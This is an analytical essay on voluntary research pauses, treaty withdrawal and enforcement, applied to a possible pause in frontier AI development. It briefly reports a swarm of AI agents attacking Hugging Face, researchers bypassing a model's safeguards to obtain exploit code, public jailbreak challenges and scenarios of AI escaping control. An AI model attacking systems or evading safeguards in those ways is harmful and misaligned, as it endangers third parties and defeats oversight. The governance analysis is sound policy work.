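Those terms meant different waits for the two men whose experiments had started the dispute. Fouchier expected to resume the part of his work not funded by NIH within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait. Fouchier's haste suggests that the pause had restrained him. The people best able to break the pause had signed it, and no breach is known. Like the recombinant DNA pause, this one probably held even though participants were tempted to break it.

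It is more doubtful that the pause achieved its purpose. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to end it "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. *Nature*, which had published Kawaoka's study, agreed in an editorial that such an analysis was still lacking. The researchers had set the aims of the pause and then announced that those aims had been met. Although their governments had reviewed the safety rules, nobody without a stake in the research made the final judgment. In October 2014, the American government reopened the question by freezing funding for some of this work.

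### How long a pause can be expected to last

If a pause has the same chance h of a breach every year, the chance that it lasts T years without one is

S = (1 − h)^T

If a pause has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, it has a 77 percent chance of lasting five years and a 60 percent chance of lasting ten. Its chance of lasting falls to 50 percent at about 13 and a half years.

The yearly chance that a pause ends usually rises, because technologies get cheaper and more people learn to use them. Suppose ten actors can carry out the paused activity, and each has about a 0.5 percent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is then about 5 percent. If the number of capable actors doubles every three years while each remains just as restrained, the pause is likely to end much sooner than if the number stayed at ten.

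| Length of the pause | Chance of no breach with ten actors throughout | Chance of no breach if the number doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 95% |
| 2 years | 90% | 89% |
| 5 years | 77% | 65% |
| 10 years | 60% | 17% |

For the first two years, a pause can rely on the restraint of the actors who are already capable when it starts. A ten-year pause also has to stop new actors from becoming capable, or give them stronger reasons to hold back, so gatekeepers matter more the longer a pause lasts.

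The chance of a breach can fall, as it probably did in China after He Jiankui's prison sentence, and a law can replace a pause before it fails. But the success of the recombinant DNA and bird flu pauses is very little evidence that a long pause would hold, because they lasted only about 1.6 years in total. Even if the chance of a breach had been one in three each year, there would have been about a 50% chance that both held. In a Stanford Law School post, Greely similarly concluded that a couple of examples were too few to show whether meetings like Asilomar work.

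### What treaties do about leaving early

A party can also leave a pause openly before it ends. Treaties have long provided for this with withdrawal clauses. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties and found that 60 percent had one. *Flexibility in International Agreements* (Helfer) reports that human rights agreements almost always let states leave, while more than half of the security agreements in the sample had no withdrawal clause. Clauses that require notice usually set a period of six or 12 months.

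According to research reviewed in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), a right to leave can help a treaty in two ways. More states join because they can leave if circumstances change or other members quit, and a long notice period makes it harder for a member to exploit the others by leaving suddenly. But a state that expects its partners to leave has less reason to invest in the agreement. In the economic model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the possibility of exit reduces how much countries should commit at the start.

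Koremenos and Nau distinguish a notice period, which runs from the day a state says it is leaving, from a waiting period, during which it may not leave. They found longer notice periods in treaties where each member would gain by cheating while the others complied. Longer notice gives the others time to respond before the leaver gets its advantage. Longer waiting periods were more common where governments might be tempted to reverse their own decisions.

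Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a state cannot give notice of withdrawal in its first three years as a party, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020. It rejoined under President Biden 107 days later. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year period had expired, so the country was out a year later.

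Withdrawal from treaties is uncommon but not extraordinary. Helfer studied 5,416 multilateral agreements and counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, concentrated in 191 of the agreements. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may generally leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give 12 months' notice (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*).

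A party to a voluntary pause can leave at any time, whereas a treaty with no stated end is hard to leave. A pause with no stated end is also tiresome to keep. The parties can still promise to give notice before they leave. In 1961 the Soviet Union gave one day's notice before it resumed nuclear testing, and the United States took nearly eight months to begin a large series of atmospheric tests of its own. A useful notice period would have been at least that long.

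### Finke's proposal for AI

In a July 2026 paper, Finke considers how an international agreement to limit frontier AI should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap training compute and then raise the cap in steps. Each step would need a condition for relaxing the cap, and Finke looks for models in treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice required to leave | Who has left |
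|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan, which gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, though many states dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
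| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | Nobody |

The treaties Finke surveyed specify how long they last or how a dissatisfied member can leave, but none specifies what members would have to achieve for the restrictions to end. An AI agreement with conditions for relaxing its restrictions would therefore have little precedent, even though most proposals for a halt assume that the halt will end once AI is safe.

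Finke judges possible conditions for ending a pause by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning that a condition is met only when the danger has really fallen. Second, the condition should leave governments enough control over their own affairs that they are willing to stay. Third, it should be clear when someone has met it. The least important criterion is whether earlier treaties have used something similar. Governments that feared AI more would care even less about the criteria other than accuracy.

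Finke rates only one type of condition high for accuracy, which is progress in preparedness, such as better methods for controlling AI and better defences against its misuse. But researchers disagree about how much progress would be enough, so Finke recommends starting the restrictions at once and setting the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose them, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society.

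Finke's proposal for AI uses the ozone treaties as its model. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them mainly to research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses part of that order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. The recombinant DNA pause was closer to Finke's design, since scientists stopped first and worked out the rules afterwards, but they needed only seven months.

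With a constant 5 percent yearly chance of a breach, the five-year agreement would have a 70 percent chance of lasting through its two-year extension. If the number of capable actors doubled every three years, as in the table above, that chance would drop to about 45 percent. There is still a case for a fixed term when so much is unknown. Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found that states choose agreements of limited length more often when the future is harder to predict.

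Any party could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took that long. A party that learned an outsider was building one as soon as construction began could then leave before the outsider was ready to train. Finke would leave out this withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

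Four months is shorter than usual, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements with notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed. A short period makes sense if outsiders are the main threat, because members need to be able to leave quickly. But it is a poor choice if the main threat is another member, who could prepare secretly before giving notice and leave its rivals only four months to respond. Koremenos and Nau's finding suggests that governments worried about cheating would ask for longer notice. A long notice period that shortens only when inspectors confirm that an outsider is catching up could address both threats.

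### Which conditions people could game

Companies that want to resume have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of a condition rather than its purpose. Opponents of the technology may try to keep a condition from ever being met. The ratings below are Finke's, and the last column extends Finke's discussion of manipulation.

| What would end or loosen the pause | Accuracy | Clarity | How someone could game it |
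|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Prepare in advance and lobby against renewal |
| A period without serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Hide incidents to end the pause, or stage them to prolong it |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Refuse to join, if the condition requires that country's membership |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Prepare for the test, or appoint sympathetic judges |
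| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | Describe an ordinary event as extraordinary |

No condition in the table rates high on both accuracy and clarity. For example, a count of incidents is easy to read, but a low count under restrictions is weak evidence of how many incidents would occur without the restrictions.

Safety tests can also be falsely reassuring even when no one cheats. In one test that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them got past its defences on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A pause that ended after the first result would have ended too soon. A company that could choose the testers, the time limit and the version of the system would pass even more easily.

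Conditions that rely on judgment can be manipulated in a different way. The 2015 committee set conditions for heritable editing but appointed no one to judge whether they had been met, so He Jiankui could decide that for himself. The flu researchers could point to outside authorities, but they still decided when enough countries had acted. An expert council would be better, provided the companies waiting to resume did not choose its members. Finke notes that governments may resist letting experts decide if those experts weigh the risks differently than they do.

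Under Finke's own design, the agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree to extend it, so a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the term to run out. Automatic renewal would prevent this but would let the most cautious government block resumption indefinitely. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the conditions, which would make either kind of obstruction harder.

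Conditions for ending a pause are hardest to game when they measure the feared harm directly. In the late 1970s NIH scientists tested one of the dangers behind the type 2 experiments by putting DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to it. The DNA was far less infectious in that form than as an ordinary virus, which supported relaxing the guidelines. The scientists could run this experiment safely in a high-containment laboratory. Nobody can run an equivalent experiment on losing control of an AI system far more capable than its makers, so any condition for ending an AI pause will depend on indirect evidence and on the people who judge it.

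## Who can enforce a pause

Breaking a pause can have consequences even if the pause has no legal force. A supplier or hospital may refuse to help, colleagues may shun the person responsible, and a government may respond by passing a law. Each of these has restrained some actors but not others.

### Gatekeepers, reputation and the threat of law

A gatekeeper can stop an actor only if the actor needs something the gatekeeper controls and cannot get it elsewhere. Harvard's SCoPEx team needed a company to launch its balloon, whereas Make Sunsets could launch its own. The number of suppliers therefore matters in much the same way as the number of capable actors. If m suppliers could each provide what an actor needs, and each refuses with chance ρ independently of the others, they all refuse with chance ρ^m. If ρ is 95 percent, the chance that all of them refuse is about 86 percent with three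 suppliers and 36 percent with 20.

Since 2009, the DNA synthesis companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have checked orders for sequences from dangerous organisms, but a customer they turn away can try a company outside the group. The supply of advanced AI chips is much more concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so if it refuses to sell to a country, it can hold back that country's chip industry.

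The gatekeeper must also know what it is allowing, and a court found that the doctors who transferred He Jiankui's embryos did not.

Reputation restrains people who depend on the good opinion of those who object. University scientists rely on their peers for jobs, grants and publication, so condemnation by the field can end a career. Make Sunsets, by contrast, earns its money from customers who approve of what it does. Reputation is also a weaker restraint when colleagues disagree about what counts as a breach, because someone accused of one can find enough support among them. In AI, the opinion of employees may matter most, because skilled researchers are scarce and can move to a rival.

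The threat of a law can persuade people to pause before any law exists. The biologists of 1974 accepted a short pause partly because they feared that legislators would impose a long one. But the threat works only on people who would dislike the law and could not escape it. A company that wants its rivals regulated has little to fear from a threat to regulate everyone. When Mexico said it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, the founder of Make Sunsets moved to Nevada. He Jiankui's three-year prison sentence probably deters scientists in China much more than scientists elsewhere.

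### Confusion or temptation

Scholars of international law have debated for decades whether agreements need to be backed by punishment. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties because governments negotiate terms that suit them, reassessing the advantages of every rule would take a lot of work, and officials feel obliged to honour what their country has signed. They attributed most breaches to innocent causes, such as unclear text, a government's lack of money or skill to carry out the treaty, or the time needed to make changes.

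Punishment is a poor remedy for any of these. It hurts those who impose it, and it doesn't help a government that misunderstands the rule or lacks the means to follow it. Chayes and Chayes preferred to manage compliance through regular reports, procedures for settling what the text means, technical help, and pressure on governments to explain themselves. They also thought a treaty could work with an acceptable, if imperfect, level of compliance.

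In their reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high and that governments seldom punished breaches. But they argued that we would also expect this if governments mostly signed agreements that required little of them. They defined the depth of an agreement as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the larger the punishment must be to make cheating unprofitable.

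The inequality used earlier makes the same point. Rearranged, it gives the smallest sanction that will hold an actor back:

s = (b + r·a − c) ÷ p

With four actors and the same invented numbers, an actor that would gain 0.4 by breaking the pause keeps to it without any sanction. Deterring an actor that would gain 2 takes a sanction of about 3.2, and deterring one that would gain 10 takes about 19. Good behaviour among actors who stood to gain 0.4 is therefore almost no evidence of how they would behave if they stood to gain 10.

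The two theories are about treaties between states, so they apply to laboratories and companies only by analogy. They still lead to different expectations about a pause that requires its members to give up a great deal.

| | Chayes and Chayes | Downs, Rocke and Barsoom |
|---|---|---|
| Likely breach | A member does something it believes, or can argue, the pause allows | A member does what it knows the pause forbids |
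| Likely culprit | Whoever finds the terms hardest to understand or carry out | Whoever has most to gain |
| What members do beforehand | Negotiate terms they can live with | Water the terms down until they cost little, unless sanctions are available |
| Best remedy | Clearer definitions, reports and help | A penalty that outweighs the gain |

Past pauses offer evidence for both views. Whether the secret experiments at Los Alamos in 1960 broke the pause depended on whether a tiny nuclear reaction counted as a "test", and a clearer text would have settled that. But the Soviet government resumed testing deliberately in 1961, and the man who forged ethics papers knew the rules he was breaking. The most damaging breaches were deliberate, which favours Downs and colleagues. The idea of an acceptable level of compliance also offers little reassurance when even one gene-edited child or runaway AI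 system is the outcome everyone wanted to avoid.

Those who sign an agreement may behave well for reasons other than having signed it. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting currency payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that much of the difference arose because countries already inclined to leave payments free were more likely to accept the rule. Similarly, companies that promise to be careful may be those that were already inclined to be.

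Governments first tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, where nobody was watching, and crews often ignored the limits. Governments then required owners to fit expensive equipment, such as separate tanks for ballast water. In *Regime Design Matters*, Ronald Mitchell (1994) found that compliance with the equipment rules was almost complete. Inspectors could see the tanks in port and detain a ship without them. Classification societies would not certify a tanker that lacked the tanks, and insurers, who relied on the certificates, would not cover it. The rule was clear, as Chayes and Chayes would want, and breaking it cost owners more than fitting the equipment. It worked because owners could not trade without the approval of inspectors, certifiers and insurers.

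### Control through money

The American freeze on gain-of-function research shows how much a funder can stop. On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would not fund new projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or easier to spread among them, through the respiratory route. It also asked scientists who already had funding for such work, from any source, to stop voluntarily.

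The freeze halted 21 projects at first. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, a coronavirus that spreads to people from camels. The policy allowed exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. For the other scientists, who depended on federal grants, the freeze lasted three years and two months. Withholding grants was enough to enforce it, so nobody had to be prosecuted or shamed.

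For laboratories with private or foreign money, the freeze was only a request, and it did not cover research on other dangerous microbes.

Its definition of the restricted research was also open to dispute. In 2016 NIH officials asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that shared a grant with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its planned work on bat coronaviruses fell under the freeze. They accepted that it did not, on the grounds that nobody had shown that those viruses caused disease in people, but told the group to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly an experiment in which infected mice became unexpectedly ill. EcoHealth disputed this. A funder that relies on its grantees' reports has the same trouble detecting violations as any other monitor, but it can withhold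 the next payment.

The government lifted the freeze on 19 December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of proposals to enhance viruses that might cause a pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function work. He also told officials to devise a strategy for research done without federal money, which the earlier freeze had not covered.

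### Control through permission

Congress went further with heritable editing and made it impossible to get legal permission for a trial. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to review applications for heritable editing, trials could therefore have started by default.

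In December 2015, Congress added a provision to the budget that bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. The agency must treat any such application as one it never received, so the 30-day review period never begins. A company that went ahead anyway would be running an illegal trial.

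This is a strong barrier against companies that want to sell a lawful treatment in the United States. It does not affect privately funded research on embryos that are never transferred to a uterus, and it cannot stop a company from going abroad. It also blocks mitochondrial replacement, in which a donor's egg supplies healthy mitochondria so that a mother does not pass on a disease. Britain has allowed clinics to apply for licences to do this since 2015.

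The provision expires after one budget year. In 2019 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives left it out of a draft budget, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later. An annual vote keeps the ban under democratic review, but companies need to win only one of these votes to end it. And because the FDA cannot consider applications, it has little chance to work out with applicants what a safe trial would require. If the provision lapsed, the agency would have 30 days to judge the first application.

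Permission is harder to control at sea. In October 2013, the year after the iron release off Haida Gwaii, governments amended the London Protocol on marine dumping. The amendment would require them to ban placing material in the sea for any listed form of marine geoengineering, unless the list allows a permit. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, which governments could permit for genuine scientific research after an assessment. They could add other techniques later.

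The amendment has not entered into force. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and by 2024 only six of more than 50 had accepted it. Under a non-binding resolution from 2008, governments should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate research. Governments readily agreed on the amendment's text, which did not commit them to anything, but most have not taken the step that would bind them. This is consistent with the argument of Downs and colleagues, though Chayes and Chayes could fairly point out that parliaments are slow and that hardly anyone is now trying to fertilise the sea.

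### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most prominent voluntary agreement on frontier AI in the United States. The accord does not ask anyone to stop or slow down, but any voluntary pause among the same companies would face the same problem of enforcement.

The signatories of the accord to "self-police" AI development are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super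 Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026; webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

| Layer | What a company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that they do not hack systems in unintended ways | Which results should stop a training run or a release |
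| Internal checks | Give an internal team the power to confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How independent the team must be |
| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | How much the auditor may see and publish |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems | Whether the committee must tell anyone outside |

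The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found that the accord has no enforcement mechanism and states no consequences for a signatory that defaults. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of naming an overseer and a committee of about ten people to monitor it, but the accord gives no such body a penalty to impose. According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), by 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

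The accord looks shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. Full compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the same companies would honour a promise to give up a year's lead. Nvidia signed the accord and could do much to enforce a pause by withholding chips, but the accord does not commit it to withhold them from anyone.

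Chayes and Chayes recommended audits, reports and regular meetings, which can turn vague promises into standards that outsiders can later hold companies to. However, an auditor who reports a breach only to the company's board does not make an outside sanction more likely. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International.

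David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that existing law would punish companies that neglected security. Safety advocates answered that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the dangers. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

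The clause about future laws could have served as a threat, but on the day of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. Companies that believed him had little reason to fear a federal law if they fell short.

A company that breaks a promise can still face legal trouble in other ways. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated breaking a public promise to consumers as a deceptive practice, most often in privacy cases. Investors can also sue over misleading statements. Under a California law in force since January 2026, large AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In each case, a careful company has a reason to promise less, because it chooses much of what it promises and can be punished for breaking its word. This kind of enforcement would work best for a pause if every company had to publish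 the same promise.

### What the government did to Anthropic's models in June 2026

Earlier that year, the US government had shown how quickly it could act. On 9 June, Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later, the government used national security powers to order the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply, and that doing so meant disabling both models for everyone.

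The order used export controls. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even when both people are in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so the rule about foreigners shut out Americans too.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic said that weaker models, including some of its rivals', could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. This account comes from the company with the most reason to play down the danger, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

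On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for present and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Unlike the September accord, this arrangement named a penalty, which the company had just experienced.

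A legal order took Fable off the market within hours, after persuasion had failed. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman complained that the process was not "optimal", but OpenAI complied without an order. Anthropic's experience probably helped to persuade it.

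This power would be an awkward tool for enforcing a pause. The order stopped people from using two models but did not forbid Anthropic from training the next one. It also applied to only one company, whose rivals could win its customers in the meantime. An actor that expects such treatment has more reason to race than to hold back. Anthropic objected that the order had not followed a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts. Companies are also less likely to report their own models' weaknesses if doing so may take the product off the market overnight.

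Governments can also use their leverage to punish restraint. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

### Chips as leverage over foreign developers

The American government cannot order a Chinese company to stop training, but it can make training harder. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, although Chinese developers have been able to avoid the chip limits by renting chips in data centres in other countries.

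Tighter controls could let the United States pause for much longer without losing its lead. As a rough illustration, if they halved the speed of every Chinese developer, a seven-month American lead would last through 14 months of a complete American halt instead of seven. The real effect may be smaller, because developers can turn to smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips or better algorithms.

According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian rivals allows, and that they should therefore keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. On this argument, the controls allow the United States to slow down without losing its lead.

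Chip controls can buy time without enforcing a pause. A penalty deters a developer only if the developer can avoid it by complying, so controls that apply whether or not a Chinese company slows down give it no reason to slow down. To use chip access as a sanction, the United States would have to offer it to developers who accepted limits and inspections, and withdraw it from those who broke the terms.

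The chips that reward compliance under that bargain would also make a later breach faster. But withholding them permanently gives China a stronger reason to build its own supply, and each Chinese chip factory that succeeds reduces the leverage the United States has from withholding chips. It may also convince Chinese leaders that a proposed pause is a plan to keep them behind. The United States has the most leverage while few companies can make the chips, so it would make better use of that leverage by offering the bargain early.

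### When competition law punishes restraint

Rival companies that agree to slow down may be penalized for keeping their agreement. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to produce less. To a customer, a joint slowdown in AI can look like an agreement to produce less.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978. It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that said they had stopped competing because competition was dangerous would be making much the same argument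 as the engineers.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, and that they did so largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three publicly replied that they agreed. The complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees about the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. The subscribers allege that the agreement would make their subscriptions worth less than under full competition.

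The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that slows down by its own choice. Proving an agreement may be difficult, because courts have long held that rivals who merely act alike have not necessarily conspired, and publicly approving an essay falls short of agreeing on a plan. But a successful private plaintiff can recover three times the loss, and defending against even a weak case is expensive. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to say less to one another about slowing down.

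That advice would do the most harm in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it knew that the others would. The companies need to tell one another "we will slow down if you do", but regulators may read that as an invitation to collude, so "we will slow down" is legally safer. Even embedded evaluators could cause legal trouble if they told one company about another's training plans, since courts can treat such exchanges between competitors as evidence of an agreement.

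Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated the companies' talks "or at least" enabled them, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because they are partly talking about different actions. Companies can share a way of testing for dangerous behaviour, or decide separately to delay a model, with little legal risk, but a joint promise to delay training is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

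A waiver has its own risks, because the companies that would benefit are the market leaders, and an agreement to slow down could also protect them from cheaper rivals.

Regulators could instead publish guidance on what they will tolerate, but it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Full protection has to come from Congress, which has granted it before. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out an agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar defence for an AI slowdown could be limited to agreed safety measures, require an official at the meetings, and expire after a fixed time.

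Competitors may legally join in asking the government for a law, even one that would limit competition among them, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to this, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American AI companies are therefore freer to lobby together for a compulsory slowdown than to agree on a voluntary one.

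## Attempts to pause or slow AI, and what the comparison predicts

AI companies have never agreed on a joint pause. But campaigners have asked them for one since 2023, several companies have promised to stop if their models became too dangerous, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work.

### The six-month letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, to include all the key actors, and to be replaced by a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including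 Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No leading developer agreed to the pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May Google announced it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, called the proposed moratorium a terrible idea.

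Nobody accepted the six-month pause the letter proposed, so there was no commitment to breach. Most of the industry could have kept it easily, because for most of a year no competitor released a model that clearly matched GPT-4. Google was one of the few companies that would have given something up. If every laboratory had signed, the six months might well have passed without a visible breach, and people would now cite the letter as a success.

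Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable objection, but companies have the least to lose from a pause while the technology is weak. By the time researchers have dangerous models to study, the companies that own them have much more to lose by stopping.

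### Promises to stop at a danger level

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into safety levels according to the harm they could do, much as biologists sort laboratories by the microbes they handle, and each level required certain safeguards. Anthropic promised that if its models' abilities outpaced the safeguards, it would pause training of more powerful models until the safeguards caught up, whatever other companies were doing.

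OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

These promises became more conditional as competition grew. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, separating the safeguards it will adopt regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It still expected to delay its work in some circumstances, mainly if it had a clear lead and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised regular risk reports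 and a public plan for its safety work.

In the inequality used earlier, r is the chance that a rival goes ahead. Anthropic's promise to stop did not depend on r in its first policy, but it does in its second. The second policy more accurately reflects what a company under competition is likely to do. But Anthropic never announced a halt under the first, so it withdrew the stronger promise before anyone could see whether it would hold.

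### The employees' statement and the September essay

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. It warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it did not ask the companies to slow down.

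The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works "only if it is done internationally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge helps in an assurance game, but it gives no reason to pause to a company that would gain by racing whatever its rivals did.

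Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

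Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and Amodei promised only that one.

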